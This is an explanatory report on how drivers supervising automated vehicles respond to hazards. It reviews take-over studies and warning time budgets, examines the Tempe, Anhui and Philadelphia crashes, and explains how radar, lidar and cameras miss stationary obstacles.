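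*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes how the drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on a rural test road near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat controlled the Volvo to create the illusion of automation. A test leader, also in the back seat, triggered a reminder on the dashboard when a driver looked away for too long or too often.

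The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary. They had also explained what the system could not handle, such as objects in the lane. Sixteen of the 76 drivers received this information in writing and the other 60 in a classroom.

The drivers had two chances to see the object. It first came into view over a crest, about 206 m and 11 seconds ahead, and the lead car hid it again about three seconds later. The test car did not brake or give a warning. The lead car began to pull out 3.5 seconds before the test car would have reached the object, which was fully visible with 2.5 seconds left. A driver who began to respond only at that point had too little room to stop but could steer into the empty lane. Nearly all the drivers who avoided the object did so by steering alone.

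Pipkorn and colleagues checked the videos frame by frame to find when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. All 55 drivers who avoided the object had started steering with at least a second to spare. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. Yet 75 of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

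After the event, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The researchers sorted them into three groups:

| Trust in the automation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at nearly the same time, typically about seven and a half seconds before they would have reached the object. But low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before they would have reached it, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 m in the 0.8 seconds between those times. High trust was therefore associated with a longer delay between noticing the object and acting on it.

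The drivers' accounts fit this pattern. Gustavsson and colleagues (2018) analysed interviews and questionnaires and found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. Some 77% said that they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, and conclude that keeping drivers engaged depends mainly on their understanding that they must act.

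Drivers typically reacted with surprise two seconds earlier to the stationary car than to the smaller bag, but they did not steer earlier. They hit the two obstacles at almost the same rate, 8 of 30 for the car and 13 of 46 for the bag.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes either. Of the 30 drivers who had to do so, and who got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds, nine crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go (26%). Among the 60 drivers with the same classroom training, those with the requirement typically began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object and those without it 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pipkorn and colleagues limit this conclusion to obstacles straight ahead. If the car suddenly steers the wrong way, hands already on the wheel might resist the movement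 by reflex, and the requirement may also discourage people from picking up a phone.

### How far a test track can be trusted

The conditions were artificial in ways that could make a crash more likely. The stationary car was an inflatable dummy, and many drivers on an ordinary road would choose to run over a garbage bag. The drivers also knew they were in a study, and two of its staff sat in the back seat. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm, and so waited longer to respond than they would have alone on a motorway.

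All the drivers faced the same dummy or bag, so artificial conditions alone cannot explain why nearly half of the high-trust drivers crashed and none of the low-trust drivers did. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. Someone who had just hit an obstacle without touching the wheel had an obvious reason to say they trusted the car, and someone who had steered around it may have remembered having doubts. A driver who was relying on the experimenters might also have reported this as trust in the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report an association between trust and crashing, without claiming that one caused the other.

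The comparison among the 76 drivers also lacks a group driving without automation. It shows that some drivers supervising automation respond much later than others, but not how many people driving without it would have hit the same object when it came into view in the same way. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did include a comparison group, which used conventional cruise control, so the two studies together make a stronger case than either does alone.

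Real crashes, such as those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, show that drivers do not always respond to danger. But the NTSB partly blamed distraction for both, so these crashes cannot show how often attentive drivers fail to respond. The 28% failure rate on the test track shows that such failures can be common even with training, reminders and a moderate speed. It is not an estimate of how often they happen on public roads.

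### When the clock starts

Kosovicheva and colleagues, citing Green's (2000) review of braking studies, write that drivers must perceive, understand and respond to a hazard within 1.5 to 2 seconds. Such a range is useful for designing roads, but it doesn't account for what the driver was expecting, which is one reason a single response time cannot fit every driver.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* shows how much expectation can affect response times. In one experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and people responded in 0.28 seconds on average when a warning sounded just as the hazard appeared. In another, only half the clips contained a hazard, and people took 1.67 seconds on average to respond to one with the same warning. People can respond to the sound alone if they know that a hazard is coming. Otherwise, they have to look and decide whether there is one.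 The two experiments differed in other ways, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

It is also hard to say when a response time begins. In one simulator trial run by TRL, a British transport research laboratory, drivers had to flash their headlights when a red bar appeared, so the starting point was obvious. In another TRL trial, drivers came upon an unexpected stationary vehicle that was at first so far away that they might not see it as a hazard. Timing them from its first appearance would include seconds in which a sensible driver had no reason to act.

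Reaction time in the Volvo experiment can be measured from at least three starting points. A typical driver without the hands-on-wheel rule began steering 1.6 seconds before reaching the object. That response was extremely slow if measured from when the object first came into view (9.4 seconds), average if measured from when the lead car began to pull out (1.9 seconds), and very quick if measured from when the object was fully visible (0.9 seconds).

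A theory by Engström and colleagues offers a way to decide when to start timing a driver's response. As Pipkorn and colleagues summarise it, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect next. When the prediction and the senses disagree, a person either acts to remove the disagreement or revises the prediction. Seeing an object therefore does not by itself call for a response, and timing should start when the evidence begins to contradict what the driver predicted.

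The braking model of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues is based on the same idea. A supervisor who trusts the automation predicts that the vehicle will slow down or steer around an obstacle, so seeing the obstacle does not contradict that prediction until the vehicle fails to respond.

This kind of expectation does not explain why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still following the road moment by moment and predicting how the image of the lead car would change. The drivers who crashed may have been watching only the general situation, so they had to start making detailed predictions again before they could notice a mismatch, and some never did. The researchers support this by noting that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. The drivers who crashed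 also reacted with surprise later than the high-trust drivers who avoided the object, but that difference was not significant by the researchers' own test.

This explanation came after the results, and nobody measured the drivers' predictions as they formed. Without that measurement, the theory may be too flexible, because almost any late response could be explained by saying the driver had expected something else. Pipkorn and colleagues also allow for other explanations, including that high-trust drivers build up evidence more slowly. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to change what drivers expect beforehand and see whether their responses change by the predicted amount.

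The theory predicts that a warning will make drivers respond earlier, because it shows them that their expectation is wrong before the obstacle does. A second test-track experiment in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) produced results consistent with this prediction. The drivers used automation that they did not have to supervise, which issued a take-over request shortly before the hazard became visible. All of them resumed control, and none collided. However, the request also gave them time to start driving before there was anything to avoid, an advantage that drivers in the cut-out experiment did not have.

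## Taking over after a late warning or no warning

A take-over request alerts the driver before they notice the obstacle, but they still have to complete several steps before the car is under control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the process into stages. The driver notices the signal and looks at the road, works out what is happening, chooses an action, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and brakes or steers. The driver then has to steady the car. These stages can overlap, so a driver may take hold of the wheel before deciding what to do.

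Researchers time the driver's response to different points, such as when the eyes reach the road or the hands touch the wheel. The most common measure, take-over time, ends at the driver's first intervention, which many experimenters define as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. Take-over time therefore includes the time the driver takes to look back at the road and take hold of the wheel. It does not show whether the driver understood the scene, chose a sensible action or kept the car steady afterwards.

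How long drivers take to get their hands back on the wheel depends on what their hands were doing. In a separate experiment by Zhang and other colleagues, drivers needed more time to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to notice and process the signal. The traffic situation seems to matter much less for this stage. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

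### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The cars had automation of Level 2 or above, and the drivers had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals until a request or a critical event required them to take over. All but five of the studies used driving simulators. Together, the studies produced 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition.

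The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 74.7 mph to travel 91 m. The standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but individual drivers vary more than these averages do. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took nearly 20 seconds in an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, and 0.87 seconds in one where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign.

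To find out what causes such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where everything else stayed the same:

| Condition | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
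| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request given instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The rows marked with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers took longest to take over when they had the most time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Take-over time can therefore depend on whether drivers have time to be careful. The same distinction may explain why the researchers found no clear effect of age, although reactions slow as people get older. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over more promptly or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

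Practice effects make the averages harder to apply to real failures. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded take-overs came from drivers who had already done one that day. On the road, a driver may go months without a failure. But people in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower than they would be in real danger.

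A statistical model of all 520 averages estimates how the effects combine. For a driver who is looking at a task on a fixed screen when the car sounds an urgent request, with no other traffic to consider, it predicts a take-over time of 2.15 seconds. This rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, and to 2.58 if there is traffic to consider. Because the model works with logarithms, the effects multiply, so with both the prediction is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. At 74.7 mph, the car travels another 37 m in the extra 1.1 seconds.

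### The drivers an average leaves out

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, and those few are the most likely to crash. An average is a poor measure of how long they take. Zhang and colleagues found that take-over times varied more in conditions where the mean was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

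Average take-over times also omit drivers who never respond, such as some of those who crashed on the Volvo test track without braking or steering. If the car reaches the obstacle after seven seconds, the experiment cannot record a take-over time longer than that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the published means too low, and they warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

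Even when the average response is fast enough, many drivers may respond too late. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), included in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers at 120 km/h (about 75 mph) had seven seconds to respond before reaching an obstacle. Young drivers in medium traffic with no other task took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. To stop at a deceleration of 7 m/s², a driver at that speed has to start braking 2.4 seconds before the obstacle, which leaves 4.6 seconds to respond. The average driver has more than a second to spare, but if response times follow a log-normal distribution (an assumed shape with a long tail of slow responses), about 16% of drivers would brake too late to stop, and about 2% would reach the obstacle before responding at all. Some of the late drivers could still steer around it.

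Take-overs on real roads can be faster. Favarò and colleagues (2019) reported 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, from which Liang and colleagues calculate an average take-over time of 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' drivers are often trained and expect failures, so this average probably applies more to test operators than to private drivers.

### How much warning is enough

The time budget is the time between the take-over request and when the automation reaches its limit, such as an obstacle or the end of a mapped road. Experiments often use seven seconds, but there is little agreement that this is enough. Gold and colleagues (2013), whose work made the figure popular, found that drivers with seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real take-overs.

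Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking over. The table gives four of the experiments they list, by Gold and colleagues, Clark and Feng (2017), Huang and Pitts (2022), and Wu and colleagues (2024).

| Experiment | Budgets tested | Mean take-over times | Budget suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
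| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

All four studies favoured the longest budget they tested, so their results cannot show whether drivers would have done better with a longer one. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable.

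Researchers disagree partly because they use different tests of success. Wan and Wu wanted a take-over that was both safe and efficient, whereas Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people what felt comfortable, and they preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. The right amount of warning may also depend on speed, as Tanshi and Söffker (2022) judged seven seconds right at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. If a request comes too early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

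Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adapt the budget to the driver and the situation. They define a "takeover buffer" as the time budget minus the take-over time, and propose that it should be small but positive. That may work at the end of a mapped road, where the driver only has to carry on driving. For a stationary obstacle at 120 km/h, a buffer under 2.4 seconds leaves too little road to stop, even with hard braking. Marberger and colleagues (2018) have a more useful measure for this case, because they also subtract the time the driver needs for the manoeuvre itself:

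spare time = time budget − (take-over time + intervention time)

For the average driver in the Körber example, the buffer is 3.7 seconds, but only 1.3 seconds of it is spare.

An adaptive budget also depends on how early the car detects that the driver must take over. If its sensors do not pick up an obstacle until two seconds before impact, the budget cannot exceed two seconds.

### Fast but poor responses

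In the experiments by Clark and Feng and by Huang and Pitts, drivers responded about as quickly with the short budget as with the long one, yet both pairs of researchers recommended the longer budget. The extra time evidently helped in a way that take-over time does not measure.

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers who were short of time or under heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard, and Liang and colleagues also describe drivers overreacting when they have little time. Hard steering can send the car into the next lane or make it skid, as happened to the driver ahead of the Ford in the Philadelphia crash. A driver in a hurry is also more likely to skip checking the mirror and swerve into an occupied lane. In some experiments, drivers who had more time controlled the car more steadily and crashed less, though the benefit levelled off.

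Engineers should judge a warning by more than how quickly drivers respond to it. A signal that shows where the hazard is did not shorten take-over time in the meta-analysis, but it may help the driver choose the right way to steer. Researchers who measured only response speed would miss that benefit.

### When no warning comes

When the same study in the meta-analysis tested take-overs with and without a request, drivers were 0.58 seconds slower without one. Across all the studies, the mean take-over time was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds, against 2.75 with one), but the studies without a request were mostly of Level 2 automation, where drivers had to watch the road and were less likely to have another task. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis come from take-overs without a request.

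Even this comparison probably understates how much a request helps, because the averages exclude drivers who did not respond. The silent failures staged by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues and by the Volvo researchers give a better idea of the danger. Drivers responded late, and some on the Volvo test track did not respond at all.

Zhang and colleagues excluded studies in which the obstacle came into view before the takeover request, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to. That was sensible for a meta-analysis, but it left out a common kind of real emergency, in which the driver could have seen the hazard well before the car's warning.

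### The Tempe crash

The best-documented case of this kind is the first death of a pedestrian hit by an automated test vehicle, in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system and employed an operator to supervise it. The car was on its second lap of a test route, in the right-hand lane of a street with a 45 mph limit, when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle began to cross from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

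The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the lane to the left, or stationary |
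| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or, once a classification had lasted a moment, as travelling along her lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

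At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that to work, and only braking harder than Uber allowed could prevent a collision. The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of 5 m/s³. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. It did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

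The software was designed to apply the permitted braking after that second only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, as in this case, it was meant to sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

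The limit on jerk was a problem as well as the delay. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when action suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With the jerk limit, however, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the harm.

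### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and ended about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status, but its records show no interaction at that time.

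An operator watching the road would have had a clear view of the pedestrian, who was about 350 ft (107 m) away when the radar first detected her. Four days later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 ft (194 m). That officer knew where to look, so an operator would probably have noticed the pedestrian from closer. But at the car's speed of 44 mph, a driver who responded in 2.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in less than 80 m. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

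The operator's last second also shows that take-over time can be misleading. She took over 0.18 seconds after the alert, far faster than any average in the meta-analysis. That is too fast for a response to the alert, so she was almost certainly reacting to what she saw when she looked up. She took over about a second after looking up, which is still quick. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake so that they could take over quickly, but moving quickly could not make up for the five seconds she had spent looking away.

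### The missing safeguards and the question of cause

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered these features incompatible with Uber's system because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands. The companies solved both problems after the crash.

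Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 versions because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Still, a 2.5-second warning would have given a distracted operator a real chance to react, unlike the actual warning of 0.2 seconds.

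Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second person in each test vehicle. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Inward-facing cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the video unless somebody reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

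The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked). The other contributing factors it named were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

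One could object that this blames the operator before the design. Uber built a car that could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block, would not brake in the emergencies that most needed it, and warned its operator too late for anyone to respond. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which gave them a reason to wait. A lapse by the only person in the car was therefore enough for someone to die. People who watch a reliable machine for hours do lapse, and Uber knew this because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the previous year.

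NTSB had good reason to name the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a show, against company rules, when her job was to watch the road. If she had been watching, the software's flaws would probably not have mattered. NTSB also criticised the braking design and the switched-off Volvo systems in its findings, and its reports do not assign legal blame. But most people will remember only the probable cause. To help prevent the next crash, NTSB should have given the design at least as much prominence as the operator's inattention, because software is easier to fix.

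### A late warning on a Chinese expressway

In the Xiaomi SU7 crash of 29 March 2025, the driver responded almost at once. Three students died when the car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province (AFP, 2025). The car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's driver-assistance feature. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and Zhu reports in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* that barriers redirected traffic into the opposite carriageway.

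Fortune (2025), citing Xiaomi's account, reported that the driver had switched the feature on less than 20 minutes earlier and that the car had already issued alerts because the driver did not seem to be holding the wheel. According to Carscoops, the car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down at 10:44:24 p.m. A second later the driver took control, steered left by about 22 degrees and pressed the brake pedal to 31%. After another second the driver was steering very slightly right, with the brake at 38%. The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph).

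Accounts of the time between the warning and the impact differ. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts it at no more than three seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second and the crash followed three seconds later, which could mean nearly four seconds in all. A worked example shows why the difference matters. The distance to the barrier is calculated by assuming that the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h. That distance is then used to work out what would have happened if the driver had braked at 7 m/s² one second after the warning, with no slowing before that.

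| Warning to impact | Distance to barrier at the warning | Result of hard braking after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | Hits at about 93 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | Hits at about 57 km/h |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops with about 12 m to spare |

A take-over time of one second is excellent by the standards of the meta-analysis. But the car's average deceleration over three seconds was less than 2 m/s², about a quarter of what hard braking can achieve. The driver reacted quickly but did not brake nearly hard enough, at least in the first two seconds. Someone who has only just looked up, or only just understood that the lane ends in concrete, may well brake cautiously at first. Pedal position also does not correspond directly to braking force, so the stopping power the driver left unused cannot be calculated exactly from the figures.

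TechNode compares the warning with Chinese government guidelines from September 2024, which suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. At 116 km/h, a car travels about 320 m in that time. The driver was required to watch the road with or without a warning, but it is hard to know how early even an attentive driver would have recognised the barrier in the dark with the lane layout changed.

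Shen reported in 2025 that authorities in Tongling had set up a special team to investigate, but they do not appear to have published any findings. Accident reports seldom become public in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers official findings on a different SU7 crash, in Chengdu that October. The second-by-second account of the Anhui crash therefore still rests on preliminary data released by Xiaomi, which had a stake in showing that its car gave a warning and that the driver was in control at the end.

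## How vehicle sensors miss obstacles

A car can warn its supervisor only about an obstacle that its sensors detect and its software rates as a threat. The car can miss the obstacle at any of six steps. A sensor first receives light or radio waves from the obstacle. The software then separates that signal from the background (detection), identifies the kind of object (classification), links successive detections to estimate its path and speed (tracking), and estimates where the object and the car will be over the next few seconds (prediction). Finally, it brakes if the risk of a collision exceeds a threshold. The Tempe test car failed in the middle of this sequence because its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarding her track.

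Sensors take many measurements a second, so a single miss rarely matters. If a camera system missed a car in one frame out of ten (an assumed figure), and the misses were independent, it would miss the car in six consecutive frames only once in a million times. But real misses tend to come in runs, because the glare or odd viewing angle that hid the car in one frame is usually still there in the next. Software that waits for several consistent frames before it acts also responds later, and at 74.7 mph the vehicle travels 17 m during half a second of checking.

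### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It can read signs, lane markings and brake lights, but a single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it from cues such as image size. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 50° view (assumed figures), a car 1.8 m wide fills about 26 pixels at 150 m and 79 pixels at 50 m. A one-pixel error in the car's width then changes the distance estimate by about 6 m at 150 m, but by only 0.6 m at 50 m. If the car is approaching at 74.7 mph, its image at 150 m widens by about six pixels a second. Like the eye, a camera therefore gets only a weak looming cue from a distant car, though software can measure the growth more finely than a person can. Darkness, low sun, fog and a dirty lens all degrade a camera's performance.

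Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after time t comes from a distance of c·t/2. Motion also changes the frequency of the echo, which is called the Doppler effect:

frequency shift = 2·v·f/c

Here v is the closing speed and f is the radar's frequency. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 74.7 mph shifts the echo by about 17 kHz. Radar can therefore measure closing speed directly, at distances where a driver cannot see that the gap is closing, and it works in darkness and most fog.

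Radar is weak at measuring direction. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so an antenna 56 mm wide produces a beam of about 0.07 radians, or 4°. At 150 m, that beam is about 10 m wide, which is three lanes. A simple radar can detect a stationary object 150 m ahead without showing whether it is in the car's lane, in the next one or on the shoulder. Radars with larger or more numerous antennas measure direction more precisely.

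Lidar works like radar but uses pulses of laser light, sent out in many narrow beams, to build a three-dimensional map of points. If we assume the beams are 0.1° apart, the points at 150 m are 26 cm apart, so about seven fall across the back of a car. That is enough to place a stopped car in its lane, by day or night, whether or not it was moving earlier. But fog, spray and dust scatter the light, dark surfaces reflect little of it, and a low object such as a piece of tyre can fall between two rows of points. The BlueCruise Fords had a forward-facing camera and five radars, and the NTSB lists no lidar among their sensors.

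### Why a stopped car looks like a bridge

Stationary objects ahead of a moving car approach it at the car's own speed. At 74.7 mph, a stopped vehicle, a road sign and a bridge all close at 74.7 mph, so radar cannot use Doppler shift to tell them apart. A car ahead doing 45 mph closes at about 30 mph, and almost nothing else on the road does. Radar is therefore very good at following traffic but poor at picking out a stopped vehicle.

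Height could distinguish a stopped car from an overhead bridge, but many car radars measure height coarsely or not at all. If a radar's beam is 10° tall and a bridge passes 4.5 m above the sensor (assumed figures), the bridge stays inside the beam until the car is about 51 m away, or 1.5 seconds at 74.7 mph. The bridge's echo fades only after that point, while a stopped car's would not. Stopping from that speed takes 80 m even with hard braking, so software that waits to see whether the echo fades brakes too late.

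Many manufacturers want a second sensor to confirm a radar echo from a stationary object. The NTSB notes that they may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. On a dark road, braking for a stopped car then depends on the camera, which performs worst in the dark.

### Missing an obstacle or braking for nothing

Software that brakes on weaker evidence catches more stopped cars but also brakes more often for harmless objects such as bridges. Because stopped cars are rare, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. In a worked example with assumed numbers, a car passes 2,000 signs, bridges and other harmless stationary objects for every stopped car in its lane. If the software catches every stopped car but mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a car, it brakes needlessly twice for every time it brakes correctly. To be right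 nine times out of ten, it can mistake only one harmless object in 18,000. Engineers can reach that rate by making the software require more evidence before it brakes, but the car will then miss some real obstacles. People in the dashboard-camera experiments likewise required more evidence when hazards became rare, and missed more of them.

False braking can cause crashes too. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, cites truckers who blamed false braking on the shadow of an overpass and on guardrails in a curve. It also describes an investigation, opened in 2023, into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane.

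Ford set a different threshold for each function. According to NTSB, a collision warning needs less certainty than emergency braking, since a needless chime does little harm. Emergency braking needs the highest confidence from the combined radar and camera data, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The strictest rule applies to adaptive cruise control, which does not slow for stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph. This limit covers only vehicles that had stopped before the sensors detected them, as most broken-down cars have. The cruise control can still handle an ordinary queue, because the sensors track the car ahead as it brakes to a halt. Even below 65 mph, the cruise control may not slow for a stationary vehicle during a sudden lane change.

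Drivers are slow to recognise a stationary car on a fast, open road. This weakens Ford's possible argument that a human supervisor is there to catch what the car misses, while nobody in the car behind can prevent a needless stop. Ford also allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, well above the speed at which its cruise control stopped responding to stationary cars. It could instead have avoided false braking at those speeds by limiting hands-free mode to 65 mph.

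### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius was broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help and was getting out, while the Prius driver stood beside the Elantra. The road curved to the right over a slight crest, through a work zone where the speed limit dropped from 55 to 45 mph. The nearest street lamps cast little light on the cars. A driver passing in the next lane told police he had seen a stopped sedan with its hazard lights on.

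The Ford Mustang Mach-E that hit them had been in hands-free mode for nearly a minute and a half. NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that its 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. Another test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but could not show when she had used the drug. A photograph the car took two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The monitoring software counted this as watching the road. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph, but it was going 72 mph.

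With a sight line of at least 524 ft, the Ford's driver would have seen the Elantra for about five seconds, but a Hyundai Genesis was ahead in the same lane until the Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars. The Ford stored its combined radar and camera data for the last two seconds. In the table, the last two distances to the Elantra come from the Ford's sensors, and the others are calculated from its speed.

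| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead, according to the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 64 and 57 m | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 15 and 8 m | Stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 |

By the first entry, the Genesis was about 7 m beyond the Elantra and one lane to the right, so it no longer hid the stopped cars. Yet the next six readings show no vehicle ahead. The Ford stored data only on the vehicle its software had selected as the one ahead in its lane, so the sensors may have detected the Elantra earlier without the software selecting it.

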